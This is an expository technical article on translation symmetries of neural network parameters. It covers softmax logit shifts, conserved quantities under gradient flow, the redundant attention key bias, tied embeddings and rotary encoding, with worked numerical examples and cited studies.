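# Translation symmetries of neural network parameters: softmax, normalization layers and redundant biases

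## What a translation symmetry of the parameters is

A translation symmetry of a neural network is a direction in which its parameters can move any distance without changing the network's output for any input. Almost every classifier and language model has such directions, because some of its standard parts cancel a common shift. The softmax function returns the same result when all its inputs rise by the same amount. Some normalization layers subtract a mean, which removes any constant that an earlier layer added to every entry. A bias in one layer can often have the same effect as a bias in the next. These symmetries affect how the weights change during training and limit what anyone can conclude from the size of a single weight or output score.

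### Parameters, loss and the parts of a transformer

A neural network computes an output from an input x using a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Most of them are weights, which multiply something; the rest are biases, which add to something. Written together as θ, they form a single point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The loss L(θ) is the network's average error on the training data. Its gradient ∇L(θ), the vector of all first derivatives, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step the other way:

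θ → θ − η∇L(θ),

where η is the learning rate. Letting η shrink to zero turns the steps into a smooth path, gradient flow, which obeys dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). The matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian H(θ), describes curvature: how the gradient changes as θ moves.

A classifier ends in a softmax, which turns a list of scores z₁, …, zₙ (the logits, one for each class) into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

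Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by exp(c), and the factor cancels.

The transformer, the architecture of most current language models, uses softmax in two places. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. That vector begins the token's residual stream, a running sum that each layer takes its input from and adds its output to. Attention layers carry information between tokens. They multiply each token's vector by learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores for one query into weights that sum to one. The layer then takes the weighted sum of the values. Feedforward layers work on each token separately, applying a matrix, a simple nonlinear function and a second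 matrix.

In many transformers, a LayerNorm comes before each of these layers. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned gain and bias. The unembedding comes after the last layer and a final normalization. It is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, and it maps the final hidden state to logits. The second softmax turns those logits into probabilities for the next token.

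### The definition and its consequences

Take a fixed vector v in parameter space. The loss has a translation symmetry along v if

L(θ + αv) = L(θ) for every θ and every real number α.

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) uses a slightly narrower version, in which v has a 1 for each parameter in a chosen group and a 0 everywhere else. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (Tanaka and Kunin, 2021) allows v to be any fixed vector. The derivations below require only that v is fixed.

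The equation concerns only the loss. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, distinguish transformations that preserve the network's function from those that preserve only its loss. A transformation that leaves the output unchanged on every input also leaves the loss unchanged on any dataset, but the converse can fail. Suppose one pixel is black in every training image. The first-layer weights on that pixel have no effect on the training loss, but they would change the output on a new image in which the pixel is lit. Changing those weights is a flat direction of the loss for that dataset but not a symmetry of the network. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, prove that the converse holds when the loss is unchanged for every possible dataset, provided that two different outputs never have equal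 loss against all labels. Here, a symmetry must preserve the output on every input. For a classifier, "output" means the probabilities, so the logits may change.

Three facts follow from the definition by differentiation. Start with the derivative in α. The right-hand side does not contain α, so

⟨∇L(θ + αv), v⟩ = 0, and at α = 0, ⟨∇L(θ), v⟩ = 0.

The gradient is orthogonal to v at every point. The argument also runs backwards: if the gradient is orthogonal to v everywhere, the loss cannot change along any line parallel to v. (Checking a single point would prove little, since at a minimum the gradient is orthogonal to everything.)

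Differentiating the definition in θ instead gives

∇L(θ + αv) = ∇L(θ).

The gradient is therefore identical at every shifted copy of the network. One more derivative, this time in α again, yields

H(θ)v = 0.

The condition Hv = 0 is stronger than zero curvature along v, because it means that a step along v leaves the slope in every direction unchanged. The function L(x, y) = xy has zero curvature along the x-axis, but a step along that axis changes the slope in the y direction.

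Gradient flow then has a conserved quantity, meaning a function of the parameters that keeps its initial value:

d/dt ⟨θ, v⟩ = ⟨dθ/dt, v⟩ = −⟨∇L(θ), v⟩ = 0.

If v is one for a group of parameters and zero for the rest, ⟨θ, v⟩ is the sum of that group. Plain gradient descent also conserves this quantity, at any learning rate, because each step subtracts a multiple of the gradient, which is orthogonal to v. Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from small batches, conserves it as well, because translation along v leaves the output unchanged on every input, so each batch's gradient is also orthogonal to v. Weight decay, a standard method that pulls all parameters towards zero, breaks the conservation law, and Kunin and colleagues measured the resulting exponential decay of the sum.

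Unlike most other symmetries, a translation symmetry preserves the gradient as well as the loss. Zhao and colleagues point out that two parameter settings with the same loss can have different gradients, so training from one need not resemble training from the other. Tanaka and Kunin demonstrated this on an image classifier with normalization layers. Multiplying its convolutional filters by a constant did not change the initial loss, but the loss curves then separated. This cannot happen with a translation symmetry under gradient descent. If one run starts at θ and another at θ + αv, and both receive the same batches, they remain exactly αv apart and make identical predictions throughout.

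### A softmax with two weights

The smallest example has two classes and one weight for each. Let the input always be 1, so that the logits are just w₁ and w₂, and let class 1 be the correct answer for three quarters of the training examples. The probability of class 1 is

p₁ = exp(w₁) / (exp(w₁) + exp(w₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁ − w₂))),

which depends only on the difference w₁ − w₂. The symmetry vector is v = (1, 1). With the usual cross-entropy loss, L = −¾ log p₁ − ¼ log(1 − p₁), the two derivatives are

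∂L/∂w₁ = p₁ − ¾ and ∂L/∂w₂ = ¾ − p₁.

The entries of the gradient sum to zero, as orthogonality to (1, 1) requires. The Hessian is p₁(1 − p₁) times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each row sums to zero, so the Hessian maps (1, 1) to zero.

On a plot with w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical axis, the level lines of the loss are parallel diagonals, each with a constant w₁ − w₂. The loss surface is a straight valley whose floor is the line w₁ − w₂ = log 3 ≈ 1.099, where p₁ = 3/4. Gradient flow crosses the level lines at right angles, so w₁ + w₂ stays fixed. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at about (0.549, −0.549). A run that starts at (10, 10) passes through the same probabilities at the same times and ends at about (10.549, 9.451). The data determine only the difference between the weights, and the initialisation determines their sum, so a trained w₁ of 10.5 is not by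 itself strong evidence for class 1.

The same argument covers any number of classes. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) applies it to a model that trains the softmax inputs directly, and its lemma shows that the sum of these inputs keeps its initial value. In a full softmax layer with a weight matrix W, adding the same constant to every entry in one column of W changes every logit by the same amount for a given input. Each column therefore has its own translation symmetry and its own conserved sum. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) prove that a softmax layer with m inputs has exactly m independent conservation laws, so there are none independent of these column sums.

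In a numerical check, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) rewrites a random layer with 10 classes and 32 inputs in 100 equivalent ways, each combining a common shift of all the logits with an invertible change of basis. Across 1,000 hidden states, no probability changed by more than 3.43 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error in 64-bit arithmetic.

The symmetry still holds when the softmax layer is at the end of a deep network, because the cancellation works for any vector the earlier layers produce. A symmetry of any component is also a symmetry of the whole network, so it makes sense to look for symmetries one component at a time.

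### Flat, spherical and hyperbolic constraints

Under translation symmetry, gradient flow stays on a hyperplane, the set of points with a given value of ⟨θ, v⟩. Kunin and colleagues compare this with scale symmetry, in which multiplying a group of weights by a positive constant changes nothing. Batch normalization, which standardises each neuron's input over a batch of examples, gives the weights before it this symmetry. Scale symmetry conserves the squared length of the weights, so the flow stays on a sphere. In rescale symmetry, multiplying one group of weights by a positive factor and dividing another group by the same factor changes nothing. This holds for the weights into and out of a ReLU neuron, which outputs max(0, z). Rescale symmetry conserves the difference between the two groups' squared lengths, so the flow stays on a hyperbola.

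Conservation holds up best under finite steps in the flat case, because a step within a hyperplane stays in it. On a sphere, the gradient g is orthogonal to θ, so a finite step along the tangent gives |θ − ηg|² = |θ|² + η²|g|², and the length slowly grows. Marcotte and colleagues bound the expected drift of a conserved function h under stochastic gradient descent by a sum of squared step sizes times bounds on the gradients and on the second derivatives of h. The second derivatives of a linear h are zero, so its bound is zero.

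Large learning rates make the contrast sharper. Training often reaches the edge of stability, where the steps are so long that the parameters oscillate across the steepest directions. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) studies rescale laws in this regime. In a model that multiplies two weights u and v, the supposedly conserved u² − v² changed by an amount comparable to its own size. The paper's formula for this drift depends on how curvature varies along the symmetry direction. The paper does not treat translations, but its formula gives zero for them because every shifted copy of the parameters has the same curvature.

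Rescale laws also depend on the nonlinear function. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* that a feedforward layer with GELU or SiLU, two smooth alternatives to ReLU that are common in transformers, has no conservation laws except constants. The translation symmetry of a softmax layer does not depend on which nonlinear functions the layers beneath it use.

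### Pure translations and compensated shifts

So far, v has been the same vector at every point of parameter space. We call such a shift a pure translation. Many redundancies in real networks are instead compensated shifts, where shifting one parameter requires a second shift to cancel its effect, and the size of the second shift depends on the current weights.

Here is a small one. Let a network with one input and four parameters compute

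y = a(wx + b) + c.

Raising the inner bias b by δ raises the output by aδ, and lowering the outer bias c by aδ cancels the change. If a = 2, raising b by 1 requires lowering c by 2. If training moves a to 3, c must be lowered by 3 instead. For a fixed a, the loss is exactly constant along a straight line, as with a pure translation, but the direction of the line depends on a.

Because of that dependence on a, most of the previous results no longer hold. The gradient is still orthogonal to the shift direction, which here means ∂L/∂b = a ∂L/∂c. But the original network and its shifted copy no longer have equal gradients, because their derivatives with respect to a differ by δ ∂L/∂c. Two copies that compute the same function at the start can therefore train into different functions. The Hessian also no longer maps the shift direction to zero, except where ∂L/∂c is zero, as at a minimum.

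The natural candidate for a conserved quantity is b − ac, the inner product of the parameters with the shift direction. Its rate of change under gradient flow is −c(da/dt), so it is conserved when a is frozen but not when a is trained.

### When a symmetry gives a conserved quantity

Symmetries and conservation laws are linked more loosely in neural networks trained by gradient flow than in physics. Noether's theorem links every continuous symmetry of a physical system's action to a conservation law, but gradient flow does not come from an action in the required sense. Nguyen and Montúfar work out how far the link still holds.

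Their criterion concerns the symmetry's vector field: the arrow χ(θ), attached to each point θ, that gives the direction in which the symmetry starts to move the parameters. If χ is the gradient of some function h, then h is conserved, because

dh/dt = −⟨∇h, ∇L⟩ = −⟨χ, ∇L⟩ = 0.

So the question is whether χ is a gradient. Locally, the answer is yes exactly when the field is closed, meaning that its cross-derivatives agree:

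∂χᵢ/∂θⱼ = ∂χⱼ/∂θᵢ for every pair i, j.

On ordinary parameter space, every closed field is the gradient of a function defined on the whole space. A constant field v is closed because all its derivatives are zero, and it is the gradient of ⟨θ, v⟩. Every pure translation therefore has a conserved quantity.

The compensated shift above fails the test. In the order (a, w, b, c), its field is (0, 0, 1, −a). The derivative of the c-component with respect to a is −1, while the derivative of the a-component with respect to c is 0. A counting theorem of Nguyen and Montúfar rules out getting a closed field by another choice, such as multiplying the same field by a function of the weights. The example has four parameters, but its function has only a slope, aw, and an intercept, ab + c, so there are two independent symmetries at typical weights. The theorem gives only one independent conservation law,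 a² − w² − b², which comes from the rescale symmetry between a and the pair (w, b), so the compensated shift adds no conservation law.

A symmetry can still give a conserved quantity when its field depends on the weights. Nguyen and Montúfar give the model w₁ exp(2w₂)x, in which multiplying w₁ by exp(−2g) undoes a shift of w₂ by g. The field is (−2w₁, 1). Its first component depends only on w₁ and its second is constant, so both cross-derivatives are zero and w₂ − w₁² is conserved. The theorem of Kunin and colleagues does not cover this case because it imposes an extra condition that the example violates. In the bias example, the field is not closed because the size of the shift in c depends on a third parameter, which the shift does not change.

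Symmetries that don't involve biases can also lack a matching conservation law. For a two-layer linear network with 2 × 2 matrices, Nguyen and Montúfar list four independent symmetries but only three conservation laws. The symmetry without one is a rotation of the hidden layer. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) also find that some symmetries induce conserved quantities, while others, created by composing layers, do not.

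This applies only during training. Once training has stopped, a is constant, and shifting b and c together leaves the network's function exactly unchanged, as a pure translation would.

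## Shifting every logit in the softmax output layer

The output layer of a language model multiplies the final hidden state h, a vector of d numbers, by the unembedding W and sometimes adds a bias b:

z = Wh + b.

With V tokens in the vocabulary, W is a V × d matrix. Its i-th row wᵢ is token i's output embedding, and the token's logit is zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ. Now add the same vector u to every row and the same number c to every entry of b. Each logit becomes

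(wᵢ + u) · h + bᵢ + c = zᵢ + (u · h + c).

The amount in brackets depends on the input through h, but for a given input it is the same for every token, so softmax cancels it. In matrix form the shift is W → W + 1uᵀ and b → b + c1, where 1 is a column of V ones. This is a pure translation because u and c don't depend on the current weights.

Adding the same vector u to every row of the output matrix moves the mean output embedding from w̄ to w̄ + u and does not change the differences between rows. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) point out in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* that the mean logit of a layer without a bias is w̄ · h, where h is the layer's input. Subtracting w̄ from every row therefore sets the mean logit to zero on every input without changing the spread of the logits.

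### Counting the flat directions

The vector u has d free entries and c adds one more, so the layer has at least d + 1 flat directions, or d if it has no bias. Softmax creates no others, because two logit vectors that give the same probabilities can differ only by a constant added to every entry. *AutoTool* (2025), a paper on how AI agents select tools, includes a short proof. If z and z′ give equal probabilities, and S and S′ are their softmax denominators, then exp(z′ᵢ) = exp(zᵢ) · S′/S. Taking logarithms gives z′ᵢ − zᵢ = log(S′/S), which is the same for every i.

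Suppose, then, that some change ΔW, Δb preserves the probabilities while the layers below stay fixed. For any two tokens i and j,

(Δwᵢ − Δwⱼ) · h + (Δbᵢ − Δbⱼ) = 0

for every hidden state h that the network can produce. Unless all those hidden states lie in a single hyperplane, this forces Δwᵢ = Δwⱼ and Δbᵢ = Δbⱼ. Every row has then moved by the same vector and every bias by the same number, so the count is exactly d + 1.

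The hyperplane condition matters in practice because a final LayerNorm confines h to a hyperplane. The model then has further flat directions in W and b, which come from LayerNorm's mean subtraction rather than from softmax.

With 50,304 tokens and a hidden width of 1,024, W has about 51.5 million entries but only 1,024 flat directions. Each direction spreads over a whole column of 50,304 entries, so it is hard to notice in any single weight.

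### Why the gradient sums to zero

Let y be the target distribution, with a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. The cross-entropy loss on one example is

ℓ = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − Σⱼ yⱼzⱼ.

The derivative of the first term with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pᵢ, so ∂ℓ/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ. Both p and y sum to one, and their difference sums to zero. Because zᵢ depends on wᵢ through wᵢ · h, the chain rule then gives

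∇_W ℓ = (p − y)hᵀ and ∇_b ℓ = p − y.

Column j of the weight gradient is p − y multiplied by the single number hⱼ, so it sums to zero as well.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the second is correct, and h = (2, −1). Then p − y = (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), and the rows of the weight gradient are (1.4, −0.7), (−1.6, 0.8) and (0.2, −0.1). Each column sums to zero, so gradient descent moves the correct token's vector towards h by exactly as much as it moves the other two away combined.

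Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, notes that the argument needs only a target that sums to one, so it also covers smoothed labels, which give the wrong tokens a little probability, and a student model trained on a teacher's probabilities. The gradients cancel across the vocabulary at each step, not over time for each token. A rare token gets a small positive gradient on most steps and a large negative one on the few steps where it is the target. Plain gradient descent adds these gradients up and leaves w̄ where it started, but Adam moves w̄ because it rescales each entry separately.

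The layers below see nothing of the shift either. The gradient that the output layer passes back to h is Wᵀ(p − y), and after the shift it is

(W + 1uᵀ)ᵀ(p − y) = Wᵀ(p − y) + u · Σᵢ(pᵢ − yᵢ) = Wᵀ(p − y).

In the three-token example, u = (100, −40) would raise every logit by 240. The extra term in the gradient would be u times (0.7 − 0.8 + 0.1), which is zero.

The derivative of softmax also shows that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *MuonIO* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the matrix of derivatives, diag(p) − ppᵀ. Multiplying this by the all-ones vector gives p − p(Σᵢpᵢ) = p − p = 0. The paper uses the matrix to bound how far a change ΔW can move the probabilities. The total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes) is at most half the length of ΔW's longest row times the length of h. No factor smaller than one half works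 for all changes, but the bound is loose for a common shift ΔW = 1uᵀ, where it allows a movement of up to ½|u||h| even though the probabilities do not move. Since such a shift has no effect, one can subtract any common vector from the rows of ΔW before measuring them, and the bound still holds.

### Identification in multinomial regression

If measured variables x replace h, the layer is multinomial logistic regression, a standard model for an outcome with several unordered categories. Statisticians say its coefficients are not identified because different coefficients can give exactly the same probabilities, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The usual remedy is a constraint that leaves one choice from each set of equivalent coefficients.

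In *Ridge Estimation for Multinomial Logit Models with Symmetric Side Constraints*, Zahid and Tutz (2009) compare two side constraints. The first makes one class the reference and sets all its coefficients to zero, so every other coefficient describes log-odds against that class. The second requires the coefficients to sum to zero over the classes, so each coefficient describes the log of a class's probability relative to the geometric mean of all the class probabilities.

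Here are the two constraints at work on a model with intercepts only and class probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

| Class | Probability | Class 3 as reference | Class 1 as reference | Sum to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.916 | 0 | 0.476 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.405 | −0.511 | −0.035 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.916 | −0.441 |

The coefficient of class 2 is positive in one column and negative in the other two, although all three columns describe the same model. Its sign alone therefore doesn't show whether class 2 is likely. The difference between classes 1 and 2 is 0.511 in every column, which is log(0.5/0.3). More generally, Zahid and Tutz note that under any side constraint, the log-odds between classes r and s are x · (βᵣ − βₛ).

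With K classes, d variables and an intercept, either constraint reduces the number of free coefficients from K(d + 1) to (K − 1)(d + 1). The d + 1 removed correspond to the flat directions counted above. The choice of constraint is harmless for an unpenalised fit. But Zahid and Tutz show that when a penalty shrinks the coefficients, different reference classes lead to different estimates, even after conversion to a common form. They therefore prefer the sum-to-zero constraint.

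Not every coefficient in such a model is redundant. The manual of the statistics package Stata describes McFadden's choice model, in which a person picks the option with the highest utility. For commuters choosing between a car, a bus and a train, income is the same whichever option they consider. Adding the same amount to its three coefficients therefore changes all three utilities equally, so the data can determine only two of the three coefficients. Price differs between the options and has a single coefficient, which the data determine fully because changing it changes the utilities by different amounts. A neural network parameter likewise has this redundancy only if some change to it can raise all the logits by the same amount.

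With two classes, only the difference between the weight vectors matters, so the model is ordinary logistic regression with weight vector w₁ − w₂, as the University of Edinburgh's *Softmax regression* course notes show. The probability of class 1 is σ((w₁ − w₂) · h), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the sigmoid function. (A bias adds b₁ − b₂ inside the sigmoid.) Fitting one vector directly removes the redundancy, and the model can still represent the same functions, but training changes. In the two-vector form, the gradients for w₁ and w₂ are equal and opposite, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes their difference by −2η(p₁ − y₁)h. Ordinary logistic regression changes its single vector by half as much, so the two-vector form behaves like ordinary logistic regression with twice the learning rate.

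### Tied embeddings

Many language models also use the output matrix W to look up each token's input vector, a practice called weight tying. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) traces it to a 2017 paper by Press and Wolf, and lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as model families that tie these weights and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as models that do not.

Kar states the output-layer symmetry only for untied models. In a tied model, the input embedding and the output layer share a matrix E. Adding u to each row of E would shift all the logits equally if it affected only the output layer. But it also adds u to every token's input vector, so the layers above compute from a different input and in general produce a different h, which changes the probabilities.

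Learned position embeddings can repair this. GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019, ties its embeddings and has a learned vector for each position in the text. The residual stream of token s at position t begins as

eₛ + rₜ,

where eₛ is the token's row of E and rₜ is the position vector. Add u to every token vector and subtract u from every position vector:

(eₛ + u) + (rₜ − u) = eₛ + rₜ.

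Adding u to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position vector leaves the input to the first layer unchanged, so h is also unchanged and every logit rises by u · h. Although this shift moves two groups of parameters, it is a pure translation, because the position vectors move by −u whatever the current weights are. GPT-2 thus keeps d flat directions. An otherwise identical untied model would have 2d, with d from shifting the softmax weights and d from adding a constant vector to the input embeddings and subtracting it from the position vectors. Tying forces the two shifts to use the same u.

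Under gradient flow or plain gradient descent, the conserved quantity would therefore be the sum of GPT-2's token vectors minus the sum of its position vectors. The sum of the token vectors alone would change, because the input gradients need not sum to zero over the vocabulary. The output gradients do sum to zero, so they would not contribute to the change. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) finds that output gradients predominantly shape the shared matrix early in training, yet under plain gradient descent they would not move its mean.

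Many newer models have no equivalent of rₜ. They use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position and add nothing to the residual stream. With tied weights, that leaves no parameter to cancel u before the first layer. The shift can still leave the model's output unchanged if all entries of u are equal and every layer and the unembedding read the residual stream through LayerNorm, because such a u changes only the mean that LayerNorm subtracts.

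Stollenwerk and colleagues train small rotary models with and without tied input and output embeddings, and test a method that subtracts w̄ from every row after each training step. They say the subtraction leaves probabilities, loss and gradients unchanged. This is exactly true for the untied models, but in the tied models it also subtracts w̄ from every vector entering the network, so it generally changes the function the network computes.

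### What removes the symmetry

Logit soft-capping removes it by changing the architecture. Google's Gemma 2 passes each logit through

zᵢ → C · tanh(zᵢ/C)

before the softmax, which keeps it between −C and C. Stollenwerk and colleagues give 30 as the default value of C. Because tanh flattens out, adding a constant to the logits before the cap no longer adds a constant after it. Logits of 10 and 0 become 9.65 and 0, and the first class has a probability of 99.99%. Raise both by 30, and the cap turns 40 and 30 into 26.10 and 22.85. The gap has shrunk from 9.65 to 3.25 and the probability to 96.3%.

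The cap preserves the order of the classes because tanh is increasing, but the gradient no longer sums to zero across the logits. The derivative for logit i becomes (pᵢ − yᵢ)(1 − tanh²(zᵢ/C)), and the second factor differs between tokens. The cap has little effect near zero (a logit of 3 becomes 2.99), so when the logits are small, shifting them all by a small constant still barely changes the probabilities. However, the cap stays in place after training, so w̄ affects the model's output.

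Independent sigmoid outputs do not have this symmetry. They suit problems where several labels can be correct at once, such as tagging the contents of a photograph. Each output is pᵢ = σ(zᵢ), and the probabilities need not sum to one. The logit zᵢ is the log-odds that label i is present, so a logit of zero always corresponds to a probability of one half. Raising every logit from 0 to 2 raises every probability from 0.5 to 0.88, whereas a softmax would leave them all at 1/V.

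With a penalty on the size of the logits, adding the same constant to every logit can change the training loss, though it still leaves the network's probabilities unchanged. One widely used penalty, z-loss, adds λ(log Z)² to the loss, where Z is the softmax denominator. Raising every logit by k raises log Z by k. The penalty's gradient with respect to the logits is 2λ(log Z)p, whose entries sum to 2λ log Z, so the entries of the total gradient sum to zero only when Z = 1. Baichuan 2 instead penalises the square of the largest logit. Stollenwerk and colleagues propose the penalty λ|w̄|², which depends only on the model's position along the parameter directions that leave the probabilities unchanged. In an untied model without an output bias, training can bring this penalty to zero without changing any prediction.

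## Shifting attention scores and the redundant key bias

Adding a constant to all of one query's scores doesn't change the result of the softmax in an attention layer, just as adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the result of the output softmax. In the standard design, the bias that many models add to their keys is therefore redundant, meaning it can take any value without affecting the output.

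### The four terms of a score

An attention layer contains several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Take one head and one token's query. Let q be that query before any bias, and let kⱼ be the key of token j, also before any bias. With a query bias b_Q and a key bias b_K, the score of token j is

sⱼ = (q + b_Q) · (kⱼ + b_K) = q · kⱼ + b_Q · kⱼ + q · b_K + b_Q · b_K.

(Models also divide scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, but the argument is the same.) The softmax runs over j. The terms q · b_K and b_Q · b_K do not contain j, so they add the same amount to every score and cancel. What remains is

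q · kⱼ + b_Q · kⱼ = (q + b_Q) · kⱼ,

which does not contain b_K. Cordonnier and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, distinguish the two surviving terms: q · kⱼ depends on the query and the key together, while b_Q · kⱼ depends on the content of the key alone.

For example, let q = (1, 2), b_Q = (1, −1) and b_K = (3, 5), and let the three keys be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Leaving out the division by √d, the terms are:

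| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q · kⱼ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| b_Q · kⱼ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| q · b_K | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| b_Q · b_K | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Score | 13 | 12 | 14 |
| Attention weight | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.665 |

Without the key bias, the scores are 2, 1 and 3, and the weights do not change. Without the query bias, the scores are 14, 15 and 16, and the first two tokens swap weights.

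The query bias therefore shifts a token's score by the same amount for every query. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) note in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* that a model can get this effect without a query bias if its token vectors share a constant component. If a fixed vector c satisfies c · x = 1 for every token vector x, then adding the matrix b_Q cᵀ to the query matrix adds b_Q to every query, just as a bias would.

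The key bias is redundant and the query bias is not only because the softmax normalises over the keys. If it normalised over the queries for each key, the query bias would be redundant instead, as Boué (2025) points out in *Deep learning for pedestrians*, which derives a transformer's gradients by hand.

### A parameter with no gradient

Adding any vector u to the key bias b_K is a translation that leaves the network's output unchanged, with no change to any other parameter. Each head has d flat directions of this kind. BERT-base has 12 attention layers with 768 key-bias entries each, which gives 9,216 such directions.

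Shifting all rows of the output layer together left the loss unchanged, but the differences between rows still mattered. Here the loss doesn't depend on b_K at all, so every entry of its gradient is zero. The chain rule confirms this. For one query, let gⱼ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the score sⱼ. These derivatives sum to zero over j, as the logit gradients do in the output layer. Every score contains the same term (q + b_Q) · b_K, so the gradient for b_K is (q + b_Q) Σⱼ gⱼ, which is zero. Boué calls these parameters "impotent". Plain gradient descent leaves each of them at its initial value.

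A causal mask, which stops a token from using later tokens, does not change this result. It sets the later tokens' scores to minus infinity, and adding a constant to minus infinity has no effect. Adding a fixed number to each score based on the distance between the tokens does not change the result either, since the key-bias terms remain constant over j.

### Early evidence from trained models

Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) observed this effect in *BitFit*, where they fine-tuned BERT models on new tasks by training only the biases and a new classification layer. They measured how far each bias moved by averaging the absolute change over its entries. The key biases did not move at all, which they linked to the analysis by Cordonnier and colleagues. The query biases and the biases of the first matrix in each feedforward layer were among those that moved most.

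Their results also show that the term b_Q · kⱼ is useful. Training only the classification layer of BERT-base gave an average score of 62.1 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Training the query biases as well, about 0.01% of the model's parameters, raised the average to 76.6. Training all the biases gave 82.4, and training the whole model gave 82.3.

Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved that the key bias is redundant and tested this on two sizes each of RoBERTa and BART, language models from 2019. They replaced one type of bias in every attention layer with zeros, ones, tens or random numbers between −5 and 5. They then ran 100 sentences from Wikipedia's article on machine learning through the original and altered models and compared the final hidden states. Replacing the key biases changed no entry by more than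 10⁻⁴ in RoBERTa-base or 10⁻⁵ in the other three models. Replacing the query biases caused changes of order 1 to 100.

The small remaining differences come from rounding. The softmax of (0.1, 0.2) equals that of (5.1, 5.2) in exact arithmetic, but Namazifar and colleagues found that the computed values agree only to about 10⁻⁹. These errors accumulate over many dimensions and layers.

They also put random biases into versions of RoBERTa-large trained for classification:

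| Task | Original accuracy | Random key biases | Random query biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 96.44% | 96.44% | 70.07% |
| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 90.60% | 90.60% | 41.01% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 92.14% | 92.14% | 64.34% |

Random value biases did even more damage. The key-bias column is strong evidence that the key bias is redundant, because the changes were arbitrary and large. The query-bias column is weaker evidence of how much the trained biases contribute, since random biases can do harm even where setting them to zero would not.

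Removing the key bias before training made no statistically significant difference to test loss either. Namazifar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small and RoBERTa-base from scratch for 50,000 steps, three times with key biases and three times without. GPT-2's average test loss was 2.9251 with them and 2.9250 without, and RoBERTa's was 5.8890 with them and 5.8909 without.

Removing the key biases barely shrinks an ordinary model, because they make up less than 0.01% of a layer's parameters. The reduction is larger in bias-only fine-tuning, where freezing the key biases of BART-large cut its trainable parameters by 11.1% and left its summarisation scores essentially unchanged.

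All of these models add position vectors to their token embeddings, which leaves the four-term expansion intact. Many newer models use rotary encoding, which changes the expansion.

### Rotary positions give the key bias an effect

Rotary position encoding divides the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Let Rᵢ be the rotation for position i. If the model adds its biases first and rotates afterwards, the score between a query at position i and a key at position j is

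[Rᵢ(q + b_Q)] · [Rⱼ(kⱼ + b_K)] = (q + b_Q) · Rⱼ₋ᵢ(kⱼ + b_K),

because undoing one rotation and applying the other leaves a rotation by the difference in position. The part due to the key bias is

(q + b_Q) · Rⱼ₋ᵢ b_K.

This depends on j through the distance j − i, so the softmax no longer cancels it. For a single pair of entries that turns by an angle φ per position, the term equals

|q + b_Q| |b_K| cos((j − i)φ + β − α),

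where α and β are the angles at which q + b_Q and b_K point before rotation. The full term is a sum of such waves, one for each pair.

Suppose a rotary embedding rotates a pair of coordinates by one radian per token, with q + b_Q = (1, 0) and b_K = (2, 0). The key bias then adds 2 to the query token's score with itself, and 1.08, −0.83 and −1.98 to its scores with the tokens one, two and three positions back. These amounts depend on the query and the distance to each token, but not on what the other tokens contain.

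The key bias has little effect in pairs that turn slowly. With the usual settings and 128 entries per key, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about 0.000115 radians. Over 1,000 tokens, the slowest pair turns by 0.115 radians, so its contribution stays nearly constant and mostly cancels. If a model added b_K after rotating the keys, the key bias would contribute (Rᵢq + b_Q) · b_K, which is the same for every j, so the bias would be redundant again.

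*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for heads without biases. In standard attention, multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every score unchanged. With rotary encoding, this generally works only for matrices that rotate and scale each pair of entries separately, because these commute with the position rotations. For queries and keys with 128 entries, this reduces the continuous degrees of freedom from 16,384 to 128. The paper also shows that adding fixed position vectors to the input leaves the symmetries of attention unchanged, which agrees with the key-bias results for the older models.

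### Normalised keys and other ways to break the symmetry

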